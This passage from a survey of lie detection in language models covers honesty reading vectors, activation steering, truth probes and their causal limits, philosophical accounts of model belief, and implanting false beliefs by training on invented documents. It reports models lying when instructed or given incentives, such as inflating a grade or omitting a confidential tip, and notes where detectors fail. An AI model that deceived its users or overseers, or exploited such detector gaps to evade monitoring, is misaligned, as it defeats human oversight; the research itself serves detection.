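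They record the activations at every token of the reply because they assume that a model acting honestly or dishonestly does so with each word. For each token, they subtract the vector in the dishonest chat from the vector in the honest one. Because the replies contain the same words, most of what the vectors represent cancels out.

PCA then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It first subtracts their average, which would remove what they have in common, so the researchers reverse the sign of every other difference before applying PCA. Suppose there are four differences, (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1), where the first number reflects the instruction and the second is noise. Their average is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves only the noise. Reversing the signs of the second and fourth gives (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). These average to zero and vary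 most in the first number, so PCA returns the direction (1, 0). Zou and colleagues call the direction PCA finds the reading vector, and they use labels only to decide which end means "honest".

On new examples, the reading vector identified which of the two instructions the model had received with more than 90% accuracy.

### Scoring each token of a reply

The researchers score a token's honesty at a given layer by taking a weighted sum of its activations, as a linear probe does. The reading vector provides the weights. For example, if the reading vector is (1, 0) at two layers and the token's activations there are (−0.7, 2) and (−0.3, 1), its honesty scores are −0.7 and −0.3. The lie detector reverses the signs and adds the scores, giving a dishonesty score of 1.0. The real detector does this for the middle 20 layers.

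Zou and colleagues tried this on situations that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to. When they asked a 33-billion-parameter model what it would tell a teacher after copying a friend's homework, it said it would admit the mistake, and the scores indicated little dishonesty. When they asked what it would tell the police after killing someone, it said it would claim self-defence, and the scores indicated much more dishonesty.

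In another demonstration, a student with a D− has thrown away the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. The model first said it would admit to the D−, although it gave "C" almost the same probability as "D" (37.3% versus 39.8%). When asked what it would say if it had to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B+, and the detector gave a stronger signal. The detector also flagged phrases in which the model only discussed lying, such as "too high that it would raise suspicion".

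These demonstrations are suggestive, but Zou and colleagues reported no error rates for the detector and left a full evaluation to later work. The examples are also unusually easy. In the gradebook reply, the model calls its B+ answer a lie, so any reader would have caught it. The model also may not be lying to the user, since it tells the user which lie it would tell a teacher.

### Separating honesty from truthfulness

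Zou and colleagues took their definitions of honesty and truthfulness from *Truthful AI*. Most truthfulness tests don't show whether a false answer comes from ignorance or dishonesty. To separate the two, the researchers scored Llama 2 chat models in three ways on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

The standard method picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. A second has the model rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-point scale. The third uses a separate reading vector for truthfulness. To extract it, the researchers showed the model questions with answers, ended the prompt with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", and applied PCA to the activations at the last token. The ranges below come from using three different small sets of examples.

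| Model size | Most probable answer | Model's own ratings | Truthfulness reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The ratings improve greatly with model size, while the most probable answers don't. Zou and colleagues argued that if honesty stayed constant, both columns should rise together, so larger models may be less honest. This argument assumes that the most probable text is the model's assertion. Misconceptions are common in training text, so a model can assign one a high probability without asserting that it is true. The gap therefore shows that the models have information that the standard test misses, but it is weak evidence of lying.

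Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, tested the same idea more directly in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked each model about a fact in neutral terms to establish its belief, then gave it a reason to say something else. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. This suggests that developers can't expect honesty to come with scale, though it doesn't show that scale causes dishonesty, because the models came from several developers with different training methods.

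### Steering a model towards honesty

If a direction represents honesty, adding it to the activations should make the model more honest. When asked for a fact about the world, one model said that Everest was the highest mountain. After Zou and colleagues subtracted the honesty vector from its activations, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. When they added the vector to the activations of a model instructed to lie, the model went back to the correct answer.

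For TruthfulQA, they compared several ways of steering:

- The reading vector is the same for every input. The researchers extract it once and add it at the chosen layers.
- The contrast vector depends on the input. The model processes each question once with "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference between the two sets of activations is added to its normal run. This takes more than three times as much computation.
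- Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) trains a small set of extra weights to move the activations as the contrast vector would. It adds almost no computation once training is over.

They also tested a variant of an earlier method, activation addition (ActAdd), which uses the difference between the model's activations on two prompts at the last token. None of the methods learned from TruthfulQA questions.

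| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| ActAdd | 33.7% (+2.7) | 38.8% (+2.9) |
| Reading vector | 34.1% (+3.1) | 42.4% (+6.5) |
| LoRRA | 42.3% (+11.3) | 47.5% (+11.6) |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% (+16.9) | 54.0% (+18.1) |

The simple reading vector, the method closest to the lie detector, produced much smaller gains than the two strongest methods. Prompting the models to be more truthful did not help, so the contrast vector did more than reproduce the effect of that prompt.

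### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) had described a related method a few months earlier. It targets truth more than honesty, because it learns from answers that people have labelled true or false. It also works on a smaller part of the network, the attention head. Each layer has several heads, which gather different information from earlier tokens. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on every head in LLaMA 7B, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

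They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads:

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

where θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the output moves 3 units towards "true" at every token the model writes. After trying various settings, they chose 48 heads and an α of 15.

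The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering doubled this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. For Vicuna, another such model, it rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose more than its score did, from 55.6% to 88.6%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger steering made models decline to answer more often.

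The size of the improvement depended heavily on the choice of direction. With LLaMA 7B, the combined score was 30.5% without steering and 31.2% with a random direction. It rose to 33.4% with the CCS direction, 34.8% with the probe's own weights, and 42.3% with the difference between the average true and false activations. Marks and Tegmark later also found that the direction that best separates the examples is not the best one for changing the model's answers.

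When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting solved examples in the prompt worked better than steering. Steering LLaMA scored 43.5%, prompting scored 49.5%, and combining them scored 51.4%. Steering produced smaller gains outside TruthfulQA, between 1.5 and 4.7 percentage points on three other question sets.

These figures are hard to compare with those in *Representation Engineering* because the headline scores measure different things. Both papers used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, on which Li and colleagues' method raised Alpaca's score from 27.8% to 31.9%. This gain is closer to the one from Zou's reading vector than to those from the contrast vector, though the models differ.

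### What steering proves

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. The model uses the property if changing the activations that encode it changes the model's output. Suppose a model answers "true" whenever the first number in its activation vector is positive, and an earlier layer has copied that number into the third position, which no later layer uses. A probe on the third number will predict the answer perfectly, but changing the third number won't change the answer.

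Successful steering rules out this possibility because it shows that later layers respond to the direction. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction. Strong steering can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use, and a model can become more truthful for reasons other than honesty, such as greater caution.

Zou and colleagues therefore recommend two further tests. Researchers can remove the direction and see whether performance falls, which would show that the model needs it. They can also remove the whole concept, then put the direction back and see whether performance recovers. For honesty, the paper's evidence came mainly from decoding and steering. It compared directions more fully on a different concept, how pleasant a described situation is. The direction from logistic regression classified situations best, but steering with it barely changed the text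 the model wrote.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a large gap between detecting made-up names inside a model and controlling how the model responds to them. One direction separated fake names from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet steering along it hardly affected whether the model invented facts about the fake ones. Another direction did make the model refuse to answer, but it detected fake names only weakly.

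Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar test on a truth probe. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe was Bürger's general truth direction, taken at layer 20. They broke this direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary of 16,384.

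They ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly small changes in it affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance alone would give fewer than one, so the overlap is real but small. They then removed groups of features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed:

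| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 random features | about 1% |
| 16 features that matter most to the probe | about 6–7% |
| 16 features that matter to both the probe and the model | about 12% |
| The whole truth direction | about 18% |

Removing 54 shared features changed up to 27% of answers. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed the probe's score a lot but had little effect on the model's answers.

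Despite the paper's title, the last row shows that the truth direction as a whole does affect the model, but its weights don't show which parts have this effect. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model honest. In a test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features pushed the model towards the word "True", whether or not it was correct. The main results come from one layer of one model, so it isn't clear how far they generalise.

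### The instruction as a possible explanation

A more basic objection is that the honesty direction may simply record that the user asked the model to play a dishonest person. In the training pairs of Zou and colleagues, the statement is true in both chats, and only the instruction differs. Comparing the statement with the model's beliefs would give the same result both times, so the direction can't have come from that comparison. The accuracy of over 90% doesn't answer this objection, because the test was to identify the instruction.

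Defenders reply that the intention to deceive is what matters, and that the instruction is a way to produce it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses similar pairs and leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. The probe may get "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest", so it has to learn from whatever the instruction has changed inside the model. This makes it less likely that the probe is just detecting false sentences, but it could still be detecting a memory of the instruction rather than an intention to deceive.

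A stronger reply is that such directions also work when nobody has told the model to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 70B. One set of prompts instructed the model to be honest or to deceive. The other gave it only an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether its reply was deceptive. The cosine between the two deception directions was 0.52 for invented claims and 0.44 for omissions, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Random directions would give about 0.01.

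A probe trained on instructed deception also worked on spontaneous deception, with a balanced accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. The spontaneous prompts contained no instruction to deceive, so a probe that only detected such instructions should not have done this well. However, every prompt stated the relevant fact, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the reply departed from the prompt rather than from what the model believes.

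Luikham also found that steering worked best with directions from the last token of the prompt. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of invented replies honest, although random directions of the same strength did so for 35%. At that token, a probe for spontaneous deception barely beat chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.53. So successful steering doesn't reliably show where a lie detector should read.

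Better training data can separate some of these explanations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. The secret bit and the prescribed answer always match in conversations with allies, so a probe trained only on those conversations is as ambiguous as one trained only on Alice's prompts.

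For a version of Gemma 2 9B that always lied to rivals, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, an almost complete reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's reversal does not show that the model had hidden the true bit or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the bit, it may have detected information copied from the prompt. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the bit is decodable, not that the model believes or uses it.

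The same remedy would suit an honesty direction. The training data would include both true and false statements from models instructed to be honest and from models instructed to be dishonest. Even then, role-play would remain a confounder. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) addresses this by defining a model's default belief as what its usual assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

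### Results in 2025 and 2026

Later evaluations found that steering can make models more honest, but that simpler methods often do better. Ren and colleagues reported that representation engineering made models somewhat more honest under pressure but left considerable room for improvement.

Wang and colleagues compared honesty steering with other methods in five settings where Claude models lie. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a multiple-choice question correctly if the user seems harmless and wrongly if the user seems to want to cause harm. No method could use labelled examples from the five settings. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honest behaviour raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. Steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

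Adding the same vector to every token also disturbs tokens that need no correction. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes methods that steer a token only when a classifier labels it dishonest. These methods restored honesty and damaged the model's other abilities much less than uniform steering did. The paper also reports that directions derived from paired examples are often not the best available.

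*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) combined reading and steering in a similar way for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. A detector read the activations before the agent decided, and steering followed only if the detector predicted deception. Without steering, half of the test runs were honest. This share rose with steering strength up to 2.0. At 2.5, there were fewer dishonest runs but also fewer honest ones, because more runs ended in invalid actions.

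## 2023–2026: Whether language models have beliefs

A lie detector that reads a language model's activations depends on the model having beliefs. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether language models have any. The disagreement matters in practice because what a detector should look for and what its readings would mean depend on the theory of belief.

### The objection that a model only predicts words

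In 2021 Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches word sequences together by probability and has no model of the world. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) made a related argument about belief. In passages that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, he grants that a model can contain knowledge the way an encyclopedia does, but says it is a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia "knew" Burundi was south of Rwanda. He argues that belief in the full sense requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood, and that a bare language model only estimates which words are likely to follow which.

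Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument rests on a confusion between a system's goal and its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, training rewards a model only for good predictions, but a model that distinguishes true sentences from false ones may predict better.

This reply shows only that language models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and others in which an organism does better without forming beliefs. Some text prediction may not require beliefs either. For example, a language model can complete a nursery rhyme without any view on whether a cow jumped over the moon. They conclude that the question is largely empirical, and that researchers have to find out which hidden quantities a language model uses to make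 its predictions and whether these amount to a model of the world.

Another objection is that a system trained only on text has no contact with the things its words describe. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses this as the symbol grounding problem. Some philosophers reply that a model's words can refer to things because of factors outside the model, such as how people use those words. Others argue that meaning comes from how concepts relate to each other inside a system, and that a model could learn these relations from text.

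Shanahan left open the possibility that a system built on a language model could have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he writes that the need for caution lessens as developers add image input, web search and the ability to run code. A system with a camera, for example, can check whether a pot is full of water, which a text-only chatbot can't do. On this view, whether a system has beliefs depends partly on the inputs and tools connected to the network. The same network might then count as having beliefs in one product but not in another, even if a probe found the same activations in both.

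*Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models represent the world and asks whether any of these representations are beliefs. Someone can imagine that it is raining, or suppose it for the sake of argument, without believing it. Beliefs differ from these states in their standard of correctness, because a belief is always mistaken if it is false. A probe that detects information about truth may therefore not have found a belief.

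### Why the usual ways of measuring belief don't work

Economists can measure people's beliefs by paying for accurate forecasts. Under one scheme, a forecaster who gives an event the probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she expects to receive 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars. If she reports 0.9, she expects 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75 dollars. She does best by reporting what she believes.

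Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not want it. Its behaviour is also almost entirely text, which gives an observer much less evidence than a person's life does. But researchers can inspect and change every number inside a model, and they can reset and rerun it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way the model marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it a level of confidence, and then uses that mark to work out what to write.

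A probe can extract accurate probabilities from a language model without finding what the model believes, because the model may not rely on those probabilities. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrated this in 2023 with a forecaster whose only source is an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. She makes excellent predictions by reversing everything he says, but her predictions aren't his beliefs, and he keeps buying the wrong shares.

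Another problem with contrast-consistent search (CCS) is that its loss rewards extreme answers. If a probe gives "Yes" 0.6 and "No" 0.4, its consistency loss is zero and its confidence loss is 0.16. Changing the numbers to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the confidence loss to 0.0001, even if the model is close to undecided. A CCS score of 0.99 is therefore not evidence that the model is 99% confident.

### Four standards for a belief representation

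Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation should meet to count as a belief. All four are matters of degree. The results below come from experiments described earlier, except the coherence results, which are illustrations.

| Standard | What it requires | A result that meets it | A result that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer. | A probe classifies 82% of statements about scientific facts correctly. | A probe does no better than chance on statements the model should find easy. |
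| Coherence | The readings respect logic and don't depend on wording. | A probe scores "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false. | A probe scores both sentences as true. |
| Uniformity | One method of reading works across subjects. | A probe trained on number comparisons works on Spanish vocabulary. | A probe trained on two-city counting problems does little better than chance on five-city ones. |
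| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write. | Moving activations along a truth direction makes the model label false statements "TRUE". | Removing features that matter to the probe changes its score but hardly affects the model's answers. |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't. They compare this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity. Someone interpreting an unknown language has to assume its speakers are right about obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, which can't distinguish truth from a property such as "true and easy to verify online".

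Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer shouldn't be confident of both. However, Levinstein and Herrmann's test of CCS shows that coherence alone is a weak standard. They trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations. At layer 56, the loss was only 0.003, but accuracy was 57%, and the lowest possible score was 50%. The probe gave an average of 0.99 to sentences without a negation and 0.01 to sentences with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", which normalisation was supposed to prevent.

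Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model might represent truth differently for every subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense. But nobody could use a probe trained on cities to find out what the model believed about job applicants. Better tools might reveal a uniform method where current ones don't, for example by showing which layer to read for each kind of sentence. Later work found that truth directions vary with layer, task and prompt, so uniformity is the standard that simple linear probes have the most trouble meeting.

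Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a test for use by imagining a model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, because it offers some protection, this is evidence that it had been using the representation as a belief. The test is harder to apply to a model that might be lying, because the effect of a belief on the model's advice depends on its goals. True beliefs help both an honest adviser and a deceptive one, but the two give different advice.

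Herrmann and Levinstein don't require beliefs to stay stable over time. They leave open whether beliefs should have to stay stable within a conversation, where a model may have good reason to change its view. Anyone building a belief detector would need some answer to this, because long conversations can reverse which side of a direction in the model's activations the true statements fall on.

### Belief as interpretation and as disposition

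The search for an internal mark of truth assumes that beliefs are particular things inside a system. Daniel Dennett's theory doesn't require this. His term "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People do this casually with machines, as in Shanahan's example of someone saying that their phone "thinks" it is in the car park. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a strict version from Goldstein and Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

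On this view, a lie detector wouldn't need to read activations. It could work out which beliefs best explain everything a system says and does, then flag any statement that conflicts with them. A probe would still be useful if its readings helped predict what the system would do next. But suppose the AI guarding the vault always says the diamond is safe and acts accordingly, while its activations encode that a thief has taken it. The best interpretation of its behaviour is that it believes the diamond is safe. Someone who wants to call this a lie needs a theory of belief that gives more weight to what happens inside the system.

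Eric Schwitzgebel treats belief as a set of dispositions. Believing that a road is icy, for example, involves being ready to say so, to drive slowly and to warn others. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) cites his work for an "action-guiding" view, which defines beliefs by their effect on behaviour, whether or not the beliefs are correct.

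A dispositional account allows for cases between believing and not believing. The quirky models that answered correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob had some of the dispositions that go with the correct belief and lacked others. A detector that gives each statement a single score could miss this. To detect it, the detector would have to check whether the model relies on the same claim when it answers a different question, carries out a task or talks to someone else.

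### Role-play and full cognition

Shanahan prefers to describe chatbots as role-playing. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he treats the underlying language model as a simulator that produces many possible characters, or "simulacra", in superposition. The first lines of a conversation might suit a careful expert, a confident bluffer or a comedian, and the model's probabilities for the next words reflect all of them. Fewer characters fit as the conversation continues.

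This description makes it unclear whose belief a lie detector would measure. When a model plays a flat-earther, the character believes that the Earth is flat, while the network may need an accurate picture of the Earth to write the people who argue with him. A probe that classifies "The Earth is flat" as false shows that the network represents the correct answer, but the character is still sincere. Later experiments tested what probes measure when a model takes on a persona.

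*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends a stronger view of these characters, which it calls realism. It distinguishes them from fictional characters such as Frodo Baggins and denies that they are mere illusions. At a minimum, it holds that people can understand them as having minds, and that treating them as having lasting beliefs and desires may be useful during a conversation. For a realist, a character lies when it says something it believes is false, so a detector would have to identify the character before interpreting a reading from the network.

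Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold the most generous view, which they call the "Whole Hog Thesis". *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes it as the claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They hold that it can know, believe, desire and wonder, on a par with humans. They argue that people make sense of chatbots by attributing a wide range of attitudes and abilities to them together. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees that traditional philosophy of language makes human-centred assumptions, but argues that Cappelen and Dever leave important questions unexplored.

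If Cappelen and Dever are right, a chatbot can lie in the same sense as a person, and there are real beliefs for a detector to find. Their argument is less helpful for finding them, because it attributes beliefs together, based on everything a system does. This doesn't imply that each belief has its own place in the network, or that all true beliefs lie along one direction.

### Which entity has the belief

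A company may run one model on thousands of machines, in millions of conversations. The philosopher David Chalmers asks what a user is talking to in such a case. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists his candidates: the model, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" that may be spread over several machines, and a thread, which is the sequence of virtual instances that carries on one conversation. Chalmers chooses virtual entities tied to conversation threads in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*.

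He supports this by comparing a conversation to an online shopping cart, as the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts. Many machines around the world may implement the cart, but a shopper deals with one cart and can find out what is in it. Similarly, a conversation can remain a single thing even when different machines produce different parts of it.

Chalmers writes about "quasi-beliefs" to avoid the dispute about real belief. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Lie detection may not depend on the answer, since a detector could compare a statement with a quasi-belief just as it would with a real belief. But it does depend on knowing which entity made the statement.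 If the speaker is the thread, a reading from a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation may reflect a different speaker's beliefs.

### Competing answers inside a model

Several of these theories require beliefs to guide action. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether beliefs do so in two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They were checking one proposed indicator of consciousness, but do not claim that the models are conscious. They count a concept that emerges in the activations in response to a question as a belief, and the model's final answer as an action.

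The test sets a model's knowledge against a false suggestion. A prompt might say that New York is the capital of France according to an encyclopedia, then ask for the capital of France. The model reasons in writing and gives its answer. The researchers take an activation vector from the reasoning and insert it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, the vector counts as encoding "Paris". They repeat this over many layers and tokens:

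belief dominance of "Paris" = share of vectors from which the model can decode "Paris"

If 60% of the vectors yield "Paris" and 20% yield "New York", the difference is 0.4 in favour of Paris. A negative difference means more vectors yield the false answer than the true one. The table gives the median difference over 300 factual questions.

| What the prompt adds | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
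| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

An encyclopedia moved both models further towards the false answer than a Reddit post did, as one would expect if they were weighing evidence. The neutral mention had a much smaller effect, so the name appearing in the prompt doesn't fully explain the shift.

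Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also added a vector that encoded the answer the model hadn't chosen. On factual questions, this raised that answer's score relative to the other's in 67% to 85% of cases, against 50% by chance. Those cases counted as successes even if the model's final answer stayed the same. This is evidence that the representations influence the output, but the success rates make the influence look greater than it was.

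In a further test, the models learned from 30 examples to predict whether an answer's dominance in their own activations was low, medium or high. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42% to 48% of the time and Llama 46% to 54%, compared with 33% for random guessing. When the researchers inserted a vector for the false answer without changing the text, Gemma's "high" predictions for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Its predictions therefore depended at least partly on its internal state.

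It is less certain that belief dominance measures belief. A model will represent New York strongly if it is considering that answer or is about to give it. The instruction to trust the user raised the dominance of the false answer but gave the model no evidence about France. This seriously limits the measure's use for lie detection. If a model knows that the answer is Paris but is about to say "New York", the measure may favour New York, and the lie would appear to match the model's belief.

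### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder looked only at behaviour. They asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same uncertain event. They tested three kinds of event, with 500 cases of each: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

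Some prompts asked for a probability and others asked for a decision. Three kinds of decision prompt described the same choice in different ways. For the patient, they might be:

- Order a test if the probability of disease is above one third.
- Missing a case is twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary test.
- Ordering a test is a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

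If the probability is p, the expected gain from the bet is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above one third. Someone with a clear belief who wants the highest expected score should therefore make the same decision each time.

A single number can encode almost any behaviour if the rule connecting it to the answers is complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore used a simple rule. If z is the belief, the probability that the model chooses to order the test satisfies

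logit(probability of testing) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z))

and β is positive, so a stronger belief in disease always makes testing more likely. With α = 1.39 and β = 2, the model orders a test 20% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third, and 80% of the time when z is 0.5. The researchers estimated z for each new case from some of the answers, then used it to predict the others.

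For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. They were also affected by how a choice was described, and often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt called the choice a bet. The description had little effect on the strongest models, and predictions for them remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule in two areas and tested it in the third.

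Asking a strong model for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers. This supports the MASK benchmark's use of neutral questions to establish a model's belief. But these experiments gave the models no reason to lie. A model hiding a patient's disease could answer all 16 prompts consistently, and the method would then recover the belief the model was pretending to have.

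Smolin and Wilder also tested Chalmers's distinction between a model and a conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same piece as the decision. A detector's reading of a model's belief before the model reasons may therefore be out of date by the time the model answers.

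### Implanting a false belief

If training can give a model a new belief, researchers can choose the belief and then check what follows from it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe falsehoods and measured how deep each belief went. To count as deep, a belief had to be general (the model uses it in related tasks), robust (it survives scrutiny), and similar to genuine knowledge in the model's activations.

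The researchers compared three methods of getting a model to believe a falsehood, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. The first states the falsehood in the prompt as convincingly as possible. The second, mechanistic editing, changes the weights thought to store a fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the falsehood is true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

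The 24 falsehoods ranged from plausible events after the model's training data ended to obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether models applied the falsehoods in related tasks, the researchers asked for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend indirectly on the temperature. Models given the falsehoods through prompting or through finetuning on documents passed these tests for most falsehoods, while models changed by mechanistic editing did poorly.

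Only training on documents produced beliefs that held up when challenged. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the falsehood for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning didn't remove the false beliefs either. A version of Qwen3 32B that had learned the false baking temperature recalled that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

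The obvious errors were more fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On a dispositional account, the model neither fully believes the law nor fully lacks the belief. A detector's verdict would depend on which of the two situations counted as evidence of what the model believed.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a model on documents that each follow a prompt stating the relevant fact. The trained model then believes facts in its prompt more strongly than a model without this training. It still abandons the belief when someone argues against it over several turns, unlike models trained on a single fact.

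Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes, trained on general knowledge, to the implanted claims. In models finetuned on documents, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. This is consistent with a sincere mistake, so, as with strategic delusion, a lie detector would not be expected to flag a model that repeated the claim. But the probes gave much the same result for models that were given the claim in a prompt, and those models often dropped it when challenged. A truth probe can therefore classify a claim as true because it is presented as true in the prompt, even when the model doesn't hold it firmly.

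A stricter test did find differences. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each new probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

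A model may still believe implanted claims even when a probe can separate them from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted facts so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting synthetic documents in general. They found that the probe had learned features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have picked up their tone instead of any doubt the model had about their claims.

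## 2025: Probes that detect deception, and the benchmarks that tested them

A truth probe catches a lie by scoring a statement as false, so it misses replies that mislead without stating anything false. Suppose an AI that manages investments buys shares because of a confidential tip. When its manager asks why, it lists some facts about the market and leaves out the tip. A truth probe would score every sentence as true. In 2025 several groups turned to probes that detect deception itself, and tested them on replies that models wrote, rather than on sentences from a dataset.

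### Asking unrelated questions after a suspected lie

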